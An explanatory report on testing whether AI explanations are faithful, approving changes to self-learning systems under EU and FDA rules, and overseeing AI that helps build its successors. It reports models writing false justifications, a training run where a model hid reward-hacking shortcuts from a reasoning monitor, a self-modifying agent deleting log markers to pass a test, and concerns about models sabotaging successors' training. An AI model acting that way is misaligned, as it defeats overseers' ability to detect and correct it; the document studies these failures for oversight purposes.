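The basic test of faithfulness is to change the supposed cause, keep everything else the same, and see whether the decision changes. Suppose the bank replaces its formula with an opaque model that also uses postcodes, and the software still prints "income too low". A tester with access to the model runs four applications:

| Income | Postcode | Decision |
|---|---|---|
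| €30,000 | Hers | Refused |
| €33,000 | Hers | Refused |
| €40,000 | Hers | Refused |
| €30,000 | Another district | Approved |

The printed reason is false, since the model approves loans for people with her income who live elsewhere. Her postcode made the difference, which should worry the investigator because postcodes can be a proxy for ethnicity.

Without the fourth run, the tester could have drawn the wrong conclusion. A model might refuse everyone on a low income and everyone in her district. Raising her income would then change nothing, even though her low income was enough for a refusal on its own. Testers therefore need to change the likely causes both separately and together. If the model's output is partly random, they also need to repeat each run and compare how often the result changes.

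The same test works on the pallet robot. An investigator can replay the accident with March's speeds instead of May's. If the robot then stops in time, the learned speeds very likely caused the injury.

### Written reasoning as evidence

Many language models write out a chain of thought before they answer. According to *Intelligenza artificiale*, on the Italian site TecnoAndroid, researchers at Bar-Ilan University compare it to the notes of someone who loses her memory every ten seconds and can write herself only one word each time. The words help her solve the problem but leave out most of her thinking. A chain of thought may likewise be an incomplete record of how the model reached its decision, even if it looks like a full one.

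Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) tested whether models' written reasoning mentioned what had changed their answers. Researchers put hints in exam questions and, when a hint changed a model's answer, checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%, according to the Brazilian magazine Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026). When the researchers rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that matched the hints, the models often wrote false justifications for those answers.

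Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava replied in July 2026 that a hint can shape the written steps even if they never mention it. For some models, more than half of the supposedly unfaithful explanations counted as faithful by other measures. The figures of 25% and 39% may therefore understate how faithful the reasoning is. But an auditor looking for a hidden influence still needs the text to mention it.

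Reasoning can also be unfaithful when nobody plants a hint. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) describes a test in which models separately answered "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?". Some argued coherently for "yes" both times. One model contradicted itself in this way at a rate of 13%, but the rate for Claude 3.7 Sonnet was only 0.04% when it reasoned before answering. That low rate is reassuring only about this fault, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet also left out three-quarters of the hints.

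Developers still find a model's written reasoning useful for catching misbehaviour. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) recommend monitoring it alongside other safety methods, but warn that the ability to do so may be easily lost.

An accident at Google shows one way a system's explanations can become less reliable. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts, meaning ways to get a high score without doing the task as intended, to the model's written reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the details from Google's safety report. Over this small run, which was not part of any released model, open talk of shortcuts fell by 61%, while signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts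 it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If the number of shortcuts rose in line with those signs, every 100 shortcuts at the start became 126 by the end, and the number left unmentioned rose from 11 to 46. Anyone counting suspicious words would have seen a large improvement while the cheating got worse. In a comparable run without the penalty, talk about shortcuts stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the drop in such talk.

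OpenAI had found the same effect in March 2025, as Landymore reports in *OpenAI Scientists' Efforts to Make an AI Lie and Cheat Less Backfired*. Google's policy is to avoid training directly against the monitors that read a model's reasoning. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, Zvi Mowshowitz suggests that indirect pressure may still be making this monitoring harder.

Like penalties, changes to a model's design can threaten monitoring. Understanding AI's *OpenAI's ironic credibility problem* describes a recent change that lets OpenAI's models think for longer before writing each piece of text, which may leave less for a monitor to read. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in tests before release, the UK AI Security Institute found that many of the properties that let overseers catch misbehaving models are weakening.

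Training can also make explanations more revealing. *Beyond the Black Box* (Siegel and Turpin) describes models that learned to mention the cues they were exploiting, and then almost always did so. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes rewarding reasoning that carries more information about the model's own output. This made misbehaviour easier to detect in all three models whose reasoning had been deliberately degraded. But a false justification for an answer also predicts that answer, so this reward alone can't guarantee that the reasoning reveals the true cause.

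### Reading a model's internal activity

Interpretability researchers try to examine a model's computation directly instead of relying on the text it writes. When asked for the currency of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands, a model may internally represent "France" without writing it. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a tool for reading such intermediate concepts. It estimates how activity in each layer of the network affects what comes later, and translates that activity into words. Their new version discards noisy cases and finds the intermediate concepts more reliably.

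A readout of a system's internal concepts can also be wrong, so it needs the same test as a written explanation. If researchers replace the system's internal representation of "France" with that of "Japan" and its answer changes from euros to yen, the concept of France probably helped cause the original answer.

Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim for a full account of how its models work. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that this has proved difficult and that the team now favours research that can help safety within about 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier, as Nanda, Engels and colleagues describe in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). Tools that translate internal activity into text already support monitors that Anthropic runs on models in use, but they are not yet reliable enough to be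 the main defence. An investigator can therefore use these tools to find a suspected cause, but shouldn't certify a system based on what they show.

### Whether explainability costs accuracy

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued in 2019 that the conflict between accuracy and simplicity is largely a myth when the data consist of meaningful facts such as income and debt. She pointed to three short rules based on age, sex and previous offences, which predicted rearrest in data from Florida about as well as COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use. Many engineers believe that the most accurate models are the hardest to understand, and the statistician Leo Breiman wrote in 2001 that accuracy and simplicity conflict in prediction.

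Rudin objects to explaining opaque models after the fact. If the explanation always matched the model, a bank could use the explanation instead of the model. If it sometimes doesn't match, some customers get false reasons for the bank's decisions.

A readable model can also reveal faults that accuracy scores hide. In 2015, Rich Caruana and colleagues reported that their readable model had learned to predict a lower risk of death from pneumonia for patients with asthma. It did so because hospitals had been sending asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, where they did well. The pattern made predictions about past patients more accurate, but patients could have died if a hospital had used it to decide whom to send home.

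Rudin's case for readable models is convincing for loans but much weaker for images and language, where they generally can't match the accuracy of less readable ones. Even for loans, losing one percentage point of accuracy on a million applications means 10,000 more wrong decisions.

A builder can choose differently for different parts of the system. The pallet robot probably needs a neural network to detect people, but it can store its learned speeds in a table that a supervisor can read.

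### Whether explanations help overseers

Gaube and colleagues suggest that effective oversight may require explainability, but experiments only partly support this. Gagan Bansal and colleagues (2021) asked people to judge product reviews and answer law-school admission questions with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's advice, whether or not the advice was right. The teams did no better with explanations than when people saw only how confident the AI was.

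In a 2023 study by Sarah Jabbour and colleagues, 457 clinicians diagnosed patients from written cases and chest X-rays. A deliberately biased AI lowered their accuracy by 11.3 percentage points from a baseline of 73%. Heat maps showing which parts of the X-ray had influenced the AI should have revealed the bias, but accuracy still fell by 9.1 points when clinicians saw them, which was not a statistically significant improvement.

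People can also miss errors in models that are easy to read. Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021) showed people a model that estimated apartment prices. Those who could see a simple formula were better at predicting the model's estimates but worse at noticing when it was badly wrong, apparently because they had too much information to take in.

Explanations worked better in maze experiments by Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023), where people relied less on wrong answers when the explanation made checking much easier than solving the maze themselves. Seeing whether a marked path crosses a wall is much easier than judging whether a heat map makes medical sense. By this logic, the loan officer should see the software's income figure beside the payslip, and the robot's supervisor should see the camera picture with the detected obstacle marked.

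Explanations can also mislead AI monitors. Exame reports a simulation by the UK institute in which OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra looked for violations by the older GPT-6 Astra. The newer model missed 19% of the violations when it saw only the actions, and 51% when it also read the full reasoning. OpenAI has not explained why, or disclosed how many cases the comparison included. In other experiments, reading the reasoning exposed problems that the actions alone did not. A company could run one monitor that sees only the actions and another that also reads the reasoning, and investigate when either raises an alarm, though its staff would have more false alarms to check.

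## Approving changes to a system that keeps learning

Even an explanation that passes every test applies only to the version of the software that the investigator tested, and approvals have the same limit. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) evaluates a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely unchanged, but devices that contain AI are expected to change throughout their lives. Similarly, an approval given to the pallet robot in March covers the speeds it was using at the time, but the robot replaces those speeds the same night.

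A company can handle this in four ways:

| Option | In the warehouse | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze the model | Speeds never change after sale | The approved version is the one in use | It may get worse as the warehouse changes |
| Update in batches | New speeds once a month, after tests | People have time to test each version | A known fault can remain for weeks |
| Learn within fixed limits | Nightly changes below a speed cap | The limits need approval only once | The limits cover only foreseen dangers |
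| Learn freely under monitoring | Nightly changes, with alarms | It improves fastest | Somebody may get hurt before an alarm sounds |

Freezing a person detector is often the safe choice. But if the warehouse changes its lighting or its uniforms, a frozen detector has to work in conditions that nobody tested. EU law gives makers a reason to leave old models unchanged. The AI Act's new duties don't apply to a high-risk system already on the market until its design changes significantly, so retraining an old model to make it safer could make all those duties apply.

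Unrestricted learning suits decisions that are easy to undo, such as which pallet a robot fetches next. The same robot can therefore have a frozen detector and capped speeds while it keeps learning which pallets to choose.

### The approval procedure

Suppose the maker retrains the speed software every month and wants to send the result to sixty warehouses. A careful release has six steps:

1. Define the permitted changes. The update may alter speeds and routes, but not the brakes, the person detector or the stop circuit.
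2. Test the new version on held-out cases, which are recorded situations that the developers kept out of its training.
3. Run it beside the old version. Both receive the same sensor data, but only the old one drives.
4. Release it to a small share of customers, such as three warehouses.
5. Watch thresholds set in advance, for example no more than three hard stops per thousand corners.
6. If the robots cross a threshold, roll back to the old version.

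Running the two versions side by side shows where they disagree, but only the small release can show how people react when the new version is driving. The release's thresholds should use common warning signs such as hard braking, because injuries in three warehouses are too rare to be a useful measure.

Rolling back the speeds may not be enough either. The learning software still has the data that led it to the faster speeds, so it may choose them again the next night. Someone also has to pause the learning or tighten its limits.

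### How many trials an update needs

Suppose a robot fails in one task out of 10,000. Over 30,000 tasks it would fail three times on average, and the chance that it would not fail at all is about 5%. If it completes 30,000 tasks without a failure, the company can therefore be 95% confident that the true rate is below 1 in 10,000. Statisticians call this the rule of three:

(1 − p)<sup>n</sup> = 0.05, so n ≈ 3 ÷ p

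Here p is the failure rate to rule out and n is the number of failure-free trials. The trials must be independent and typical of real use. A single failure raises the number of trials needed to about 47,000.

A robot that does 2,000 tasks a day takes 15 days to complete 30,000, so one that updates itself every night never runs one version long enough to pass. A failure rate of 1 in 10,000 is also a lax target, since it would mean one failure every five days. If a failure means a broken leg, the company might want a rate below 1 in 10 million, which would take one robot 41 years to demonstrate.

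Sixty robots running identical software could complete 30,000 tasks in six hours, but this would expose sixty workplaces to an unproven version. If each robot learns its own speeds, the robots are also no longer running identical software.

The most useful workaround is to limit what an update can affect. If a separate governor holds the robot to 1 metre a second at a blind corner, slow enough to stop in time, engineers can test the governor thoroughly once. No nightly update, however bad, can then make the robot take the corner faster. But the cap doesn't control which routes the robot learns, so it might still learn one that passes the canteen door at noon, when it's busy.

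Another way is to test only what has changed. If an update alters the robot's decision in 2% of recorded tasks, the evidence for the old version still covers the other 98%. To show that the update adds fewer than one failure per 10,000 tasks, the company has to show that fewer than 1 in 200 of the altered decisions fail, because 2% of 1/200 is 1/10,000. That takes only 600 failure-free trials of the altered decisions.

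At 40 a day, those 600 cases would still take 15 days to occur in normal operation. Engineers could run them overnight in a simulator, but the result would then depend on how realistic the simulator is and whether the recorded tasks are typical.

### How careful approval can still fail

A series of small changes can add up to a dangerous one. Suppose a reviewer rejects any update that raises a speed by more than 2%, and a robot raises its cornering speed by 1% every night. All the updates pass, but after seventy nights the speed has doubled from 1 to 2 metres a second and the distance the robot needs to stop has roughly tripled. The reviewer should compare each update with the last version that somebody fully assessed, as well as with the previous night's version.

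Tests also become less reliable with reuse. Suppose developers try 100 versions, each right 90% of the time, on the same 1,000 held-out cases. The best score will probably be around 92%, just by luck. If the developers keep that version and build on it, they gradually fit the software to the test. They could detect this by using cases that neither they nor the software have seen for the final decision.

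Feedback loops are harder to spot. As the robot takes the corner faster, workers learn to avoid the corner. The robot then meets fewer people there, and its software may speed it up again in response. Near misses fall, but the danger rises for anyone who does step out, such as a new employee. The company could catch this by counting near misses per person encountered rather than per day, or by keeping one robot at the old speed for comparison.

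### Substantial modification in EU law

Under Article 43(4) of the AI Act, a substantial modification to a high-risk system triggers a new conformity assessment. The definition of substantial modification in Article 3(23) excludes planned changes, so a provider can let a system keep learning without a new assessment each time, as long as the provider determined the changes in advance and described them in the technical documentation.

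*Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act doesn't specify how detailed the description must be. A description such as "speeds may change" would permit almost anything, while "corner speeds may vary between 0.5 and 1 metre a second, after these tests" gives an assessor specific limits and tests to approve. A provider that writes the vaguer version also risks a regulator later deciding that the change was never planned.

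Article 15(4) also requires developers of systems that keep learning to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. They must address any such feedback loops with suitable measures.

Because of the 2026 amendment, these articles will not bind the pallet robot's maker directly. The European Union is moving some of the requirements into machinery law, including Article 15, so the duty on feedback loops should carry over. The exception for predetermined changes may not carry over, because Article 43 is not among the requirements being moved.

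The European Union's Machinery Regulation defines substantial modification more narrowly. A change qualifies only if the manufacturer did not foresee or plan it and it creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk. Addressing that hazard or risk must also require either new guards or protective devices whose addition involves altering the safety control system, or extra measures for stability or mechanical strength.

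The robot's rising speed probably does not meet this test, because the maker planned for the speeds to change and the remedy may be only a lower cap. A change that doubled the robot's speed and led to a broken leg could therefore require no new assessment. The regulation relies instead on the maker's original risk assessment, which has to anticipate such changes before the robot has learned anything.

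### What counts as "self-evolving behaviour"

The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* (2023) lists six categories of machinery that an outside body must assess. Two cover machine-learning systems that ensure safety functions and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". One covers safety components sold separately, and the other covers machines with such systems built in, for which the outside body assesses only the system.

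The regulation doesn't define the phrase. Intertek (2025) reads it broadly, to include models that developers trained before sale and then froze. It argues that the unpredictability comes from the training, whether or not the model keeps learning. Intertek sells testing and certification, so it would gain from this reading. In its slides, the law firm Osborne Clarke (2026) reads the phrase more narrowly, excluding software that can neither learn nor evolve, and apparently also systems that have finished training.

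The narrow reading is closer to the regulation's wording, because a frozen model doesn't evolve and the regulation elsewhere uses "self-evolving" for behaviour that changes during a machine's life. But the likely purpose supports the broad reading, since most learned safety systems in use are frozen, and a frozen neural network can still miss a worker in an unfamiliar uniform.

If the pallet robot's person detector counts as self-evolving even when frozen, an outside body must assess it. Otherwise, it probably belongs with ordinary devices for detecting people. According to the minutes of the European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026), makers can assess such devices themselves only if they fully apply harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements. Participants worried that existing standards cover AI only partly, so for now a maker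 may need the outside body either way.

Official guidance has not settled the dispute. IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* reports that in October 2026 the drafters of the Commission's guide had not agreed on the text on AI safety functions. The Commission's guide will not be binding even when it is finished. Since the regulation applies from 20 January 2027, a cautious maker would book the assessment now.

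The maker can then choose a procedure. A handout from VDMA, the German association of machine makers, lists full quality assurance, verification of a single unit, and type examination followed by production checks. Full quality assurance probably suits frequent updates best, because the assessor examines how the maker designs and tests its products, whereas a type examination covers one design.

### Change plans for medical devices

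The FDA has gone furthest in approving changes before they are made. Its *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that a manufacturer's plan describe the planned modifications, set out the methods for developing, validating and introducing them, and assess their impact. The FDA reviews the plan together with the device, after which the manufacturer can make each change in the plan without a new submission.

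*Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* states that an approved plan is "not blanket permission for autonomous learning". The plan also does not allow new uses or unrestricted replacement of the model. In practice, this looks more like updating in batches than a robot adjusting itself overnight.

One such update was to Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a lung disease. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes the conditions the update had to meet. The new version had to reach the same targets as the original for sensitivity (the share of patients with the disease it identifies) and specificity (the share of people without it that it correctly clears). No patient's data could appear in both the training set and the final test. The developers also had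 to show that the new version was not inferior to the previous one in subgroups of patients.

Keeping the original targets protects against gradual decline. If the developers had only compared each version with the one before and accepted a loss of up to two percentage points, performance could have fallen by twenty points over ten updates. The subgroup check may still have this weakness, because it uses the previous version as its baseline. Accuracy for a small group of patients could fall a little with each update while the overall figures stayed on target.

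Few manufacturers use these plans. *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that Patryk Dabek and colleagues found an authorised plan for only 43 (5.4%) of 794 AI-enabled devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025. Dabek and colleagues call this a possible missed opportunity and say the barriers remain unidentified. Timing may partly explain the low number, since the FDA first issued final guidance in December 2024. Some manufacturers may also not want to change a product that sells well.

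The plans are also hard for outsiders to check. According to *Predetermined Change Control Plans*, the FDA recommends a public summary of the planned changes, the tests, the required performance and how users will hear about updates. Dabek and colleagues looked for a list of modifications, a protocol, an impact assessment and a notification plan, and found all four for only 72% of the plans. A hospital that buys a device with one of the other plans may not know what the manufacturer can change or whether anyone will tell its doctors about updates.

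### Proving that a change is an improvement

In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a design that would need no trials. His Gödel machine rewrites its own code only after proving that the rewrite increases its expected utility, meaning the score it expects to achieve. It may rewrite any part of itself under this rule, including the part that searches for proofs.

A proof covers every case that its assumptions allow, which no number of trials can do. But the assumptions have to describe the machine, its surroundings and what counts as utility. If they include a floor that is always dry, a provably better change may still make the robot skid when the floor is wet. If utility counts pallets but not injuries, the machine could prove that it should take the corner faster. Useful proofs about complicated software are very hard to find, and *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026)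 notes that a feasible implementation remained out of reach until capable language-model agents arrived.

*Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) introduced a system that replaces the proof with tests. The system keeps an archive of coding agents. In each round it selects some of them as parents, and each parent modifies its own code to produce a new agent. The system tests the new agents on programming tasks, adds those that still work to the archive and discards the rest. Keeping many agents rather than only the best one lets it return to a version that looked unpromising at first.

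The best agent's score rose from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. The underlying language model stayed frozen, so the gains came from changes to the agents' tools and working methods.

The researchers ran the agents in sandboxes with time limits, monitored them, and recorded every agent's ancestry. The system could not modify the process that maintained the archive and selected parents.

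These safeguards did not prevent cheating. In one experiment, the researchers tried to stop agents from falsely claiming that they had used a tool. The test relied on special markers in the agents' logs. One agent got a perfect score by removing the markers, despite instructions not to. The ancestry records let the researchers see what it had done, but a company that looked only at the scores would have approved this agent first. The test should therefore run on software that the agent can't edit.

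According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent*, two other systems, Hyperagents and Gödel Agent, can also edit the procedure they use to modify themselves. Approving one version of such a system gives less assurance about the next, because the way it makes changes may also have changed.

*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which judges an agent by how well all its descendants perform. The reasoning is that an agent with a good score may still be a poor starting point for further improvement. An assessor who tests only one version of a self-modifying system has the same problem, because a safe version can have unsafe descendants.

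Live-SWE-Agent changes its own tools while working on a task. An assessor has no chance to test each new version before the agent uses it, so they can only approve the limits around the agent, such as its sandbox and credentials.

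## Reviewing AI that helps to build its successors

The Darwin Gödel Machine rewrote its agents' tools but did not change the language model they ran on. AI companies now use their models to help build the next model, which brings them close to the recursive self-improvement that, under Asilomar principle 22, should be strictly controlled.

When the pallet robot learns new speeds, engineers can check it with a stopwatch and a brake test that the robot had no part in making. An AI company has a harder job, because its current model writes code for the next one, runs experiments and monitors the training. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 455*, notes that AI researchers increasingly use AI systems to write the tests and check the code too. If the current model leaves a mistake in a safety test, the next model could pass when it should have failed, and then help to write the test for the model after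 it.

A model that tried to protect its goals from training could also do this on purpose. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, describes models that could manipulate their successors' training and the evidence people use to judge whether those successors are safe. Once AI does much of the research behind a risk assessment, Anthropic wants assessors to consider that much of the key evidence may be suspect.

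Approving changes in advance doesn't help much here, because nobody can list what a research programme will discover in the way that the maker of a medical device can list its next few updates.

### How much of the research AI already does

According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, the company's agents completed an estimated 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks unaided in October, up from 23% in March. For tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. It varied widely with the kind of work, as these figures from OpenAI and TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software* show:

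| Work | Estimated success rate |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Writing code that serves models to users | 25% |

The agents do best at monitoring training runs, which is where a person could notice something going wrong with the next model.

OpenAI warned that part of the rise since March may come from a change in what researchers delegate, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). If researchers gave agents equal numbers of monitoring and serving tasks, the average success rate would be 52%. Raising the share of monitoring tasks to 80% would increase that rate to 68% without any improvement in the agents.

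An earlier instalment of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), from September, announced that the company had built an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Its agents still needed a lot of help. Over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. OpenAI used an AI agent to classify which tasks had succeeded, so this figure depends partly on that agent's accuracy.

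People still supply most of the ideas. Infobae reports that OpenAI's pretraining researchers credited people with every central idea behind GPT-6 Astra, released in September. For GPT-6.2 Astra, two months later, they described developing ideas in conversation with Codex, the company's coding agent. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their lead in ideas for long. Others complained of "AI slop" that someone has to check closely before the company uses a lot of computing power on it.

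Tests of open-ended research give a lower estimate of what AI can do alone. Normal Tech's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes two case studies in which agents had six days and thousands of dollars of computing power to work on the central question of an unpublished paper. The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the papers' original authors rejected the results. Normal Tech argues that most benchmarks miss this weakness because they use narrow tasks whose answers are easy to verify.

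AI can speed up a company's research without doing any of it alone. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR's November assessment found that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR measured this by benchmark scores and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the benchmark analysis, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included.

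Anthropic employees who used its best internal model thought it made them about 12 times as productive. Such estimates deserve suspicion. In May, METR had criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample and its framing, and warned that people rarely give well-calibrated answers to such questions. But a large gain for individuals can also produce a much smaller one for the company. If AI makes half the work 12 times faster and the other half no faster, the whole speeds up by:

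1 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5/12) ≈ 1.85

Even if AI did half of the work instantly, the pace would only double, because the other half would take as long as before. Thomas Kwa of METR makes a similar argument about code, though he notes that some of his colleagues disagree.

### What the developers' thresholds trigger

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each set thresholds for how much automation of AI research would call for stronger safeguards. Anthropic's are in the July 2026 version of its policy. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025) has a "High" and a "Critical" level, and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025) has separate levels for acceleration and automation.

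| Framework | Threshold | What it triggers |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | AI could replace all its researchers at no more than five times the cost, or AI plausibly helps to double the pace of progress | Stronger security, logs of all critical development work, alignment tests, outside review of risk reports |
| OpenAI, High | AI helps each researcher as much as a very good mid-career engineer would have in 2024 | Security against theft of the model |
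| OpenAI, Critical | Fully automated research, or a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 | A halt to development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
| Google DeepMind, acceleration | AI makes progress substantially faster than in the past | Tighter security, and a safety case before release or large-scale internal use |
| Google DeepMind, automation | AI could do the work of any Google team that improves AI, at similar cost | The same, with stronger security |

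Each company decides for itself whether it has crossed a threshold. Anthropic's policy treats its threshold as met "if we determine" that it is. Under OpenAI's framework, an internal safety group advises the company's leaders, who make the decision with oversight from a board committee. Google leaves the decision on a safety case to a corporate governance body. An outside evaluator such as METR can publicly disagree with these companies but can't overrule them.

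Anthropic's doubling means two years of progress in one, which is a higher bar than it sounds. If a normal year multiplies a company's effective computing power by 9, a doubled year multiplies it by 9 × 9 = 81, not by 18. METR's estimate of 1.9 is very close to this threshold. Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's Ajeya Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed it. Someone who prefers the estimate of 1.4 could reasonably disagree, and the threshold is not much use as a warning if the choice of benchmarks decides whether it has been crossed.

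In March 2025 Anthropic set a separate, earlier threshold for models that could fully automate entry-level AI research. The July 2026 text no longer has it. The test is now replacing every researcher, or the doubling, and Anthropic says only that it "may be sensible" to add earlier thresholds.

After a threshold is crossed, Anthropic's own plan calls for steps on security, logging, testing and publication. Its recommendations for the whole industry are stricter, and say that even the chief executive should be unable to bypass the rules on using the models. Anthropic declines to commit to these recommendations unilaterally, arguing that if careful developers stopped, careless ones would set the pace. This is a real problem, but every developer can make the same argument about the others.

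OpenAI may already have passed its High level. In an internal survey that Infobae describes, 27 of 28 researchers preferred the latest internal model to a mid-career engineer plus a 2024 model, a comparison close to the one in OpenAI's framework. Google is further from its thresholds, by its own account. FutureSearch (2026), a forecasting company, reports that the model card for Gemini 4 Argon lists both levels as not reached, and estimates a chance of about 30% that Google reports crossing one by late 2027.

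### What the law requires

The EU AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. The EU's voluntary code of practice of July 2025 lists automating AI research among the capabilities providers should consider. But the Act does not cover research and development on a model before it goes on the market. Anthropic's acceleration came from unreleased models, so the Act may apply to such a model only after it has helped to build the next one.

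California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, deals with this more directly. A large developer must publish a framework that covers catastrophic risks from using its models internally, including the risk that a model evades oversight. It must also send the state a summary of its assessments of those risks, normally every three months. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, adds a duty to report safety incidents within 72 hours.

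These laws don't set a level of automation at which a company must stop, nor do they require a person to review AI-written code. Perez finds that US state laws on AI require reporting, assessment or disclosure but give nobody the power to interrupt a system. At the federal level, President Trump's executive order of June 2026 states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing or approval for developing new models.

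### How many reviewers it would take

Suppose a company's agents change 200,000 lines of code a day, and a careful reviewer can cover 1,500. To read everything, the company needs:

200,000 ÷ 1,500 ≈ 133 reviewers

If the agents also work at weekends and the reviewers don't, it needs 187 reviewers. The agents' output may also grow quickly. The median OpenAI researcher's use of agents, priced at list rates, rose by 62% from September to October. If the lines of code rose as fast, the number of reviewers needed would rise from 133 to 216 within a month.

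A large AI company could afford 133 reviewers, but they would need much the same skills as its researchers. They would also have to stay alert through 1,500 lines every day, and the evidence on approval fatigue gives little reason to expect that.

The company could review a random sample instead. If the 200,000 lines come in 1,000 changes of 200 lines each, ten reviewers can read 75 changes a day. If 1% of the changes contain the same kind of flaw, the reviewers have a 54% chance of reading one of them on the first day and a 98% chance within five days. But one altered line in the code that grades safety tests could matter more than thousands of ordinary bugs, and if an agent sabotages only one change, the chance that anyone reads it is 7.5%.

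Reviewing only the high-risk parts deals with that case better. If 5% of the lines affect safety tests, monitoring, access rights or training rewards, seven people can read them all. But this leaves the company unprotected against dangers in code that nobody classed as high-risk, such as a routine script that loads data and silently drops the examples a safety test needs. People should draw up the list of high-risk parts, since an agent could leave out parts that contain its own mistakes.

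AI reviewers can read every line, and Anthropic's plan already includes using AI to search its development logs for suspicious behaviour by people and by models. But AI reviewers are less independent, because they may share blind spots with the agents that wrote the code. Suppose the agents introduce 100 serious flaws, and an unrelated reviewer catches 90 of them. A copy of the agent that wrote the code might not recognise half of the 100 as flaws. If it caught 90% of the rest, it would find 45 and miss 55. A model from another developer would probably share fewer blind spots, but the company would have to show its code to a competitor's model.

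These methods work better together. AI reviewers could read everything, while seven people read the high-risk code and ten more read a random sample of what the AI reviewers had passed. Planting flaws in the code would show how many each group misses. Seventeen people are far easier to find than 133, but if the AI reviewers missed a single act of sabotage outside the high-risk code, the human reviewers would usually miss it too.

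Reading code also doesn't show whether a research result is true. If a safety decision depends on a result, somebody has to rerun the experiment.

### Whether to slow down

A company can also slow its agents when its reviewers can't keep up. In July 2026, 1,293 employees of leading AI companies called for an international capacity to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Perez lists Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive; Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist; and Shane Legg of Google DeepMind among the signatories. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that in early September Pachocki called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules.

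In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build AI. The second was that the agents that broke into Hugging Face had shown what a badly aligned group of agents could do. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers.

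He proposed placing outside evaluators in each company, setting common standards and limits on the rate of progress among companies in democratic countries, and coordinating with authoritarian governments where possible. He argued that an extra year or two would let researchers learn much more from current models about how alignment fails. He thought extra time would have been pointless in 2023, when models were too weak to show the problems.

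Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceX and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind agreed with him, according to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?*. Altman saw no need to wait for legislation or an exemption from competition law. Microsoft's Satya Nadella backed independent auditors but insisted that a handful of companies must not control the technology.

Jensen Huang, who runs the chip maker Nvidia, and the investor David Sacks objected to collective action, The Indian Express (2026) reports. Sacks also questioned Amodei's motives. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) argues that Amodei's company should not help set the speed for everyone else, because it was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. This is a good argument for having governments set the limits, but it doesn't show that the limits are unnecessary. Huang also has a commercial interest,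 because Nvidia sells more chips when development is faster.

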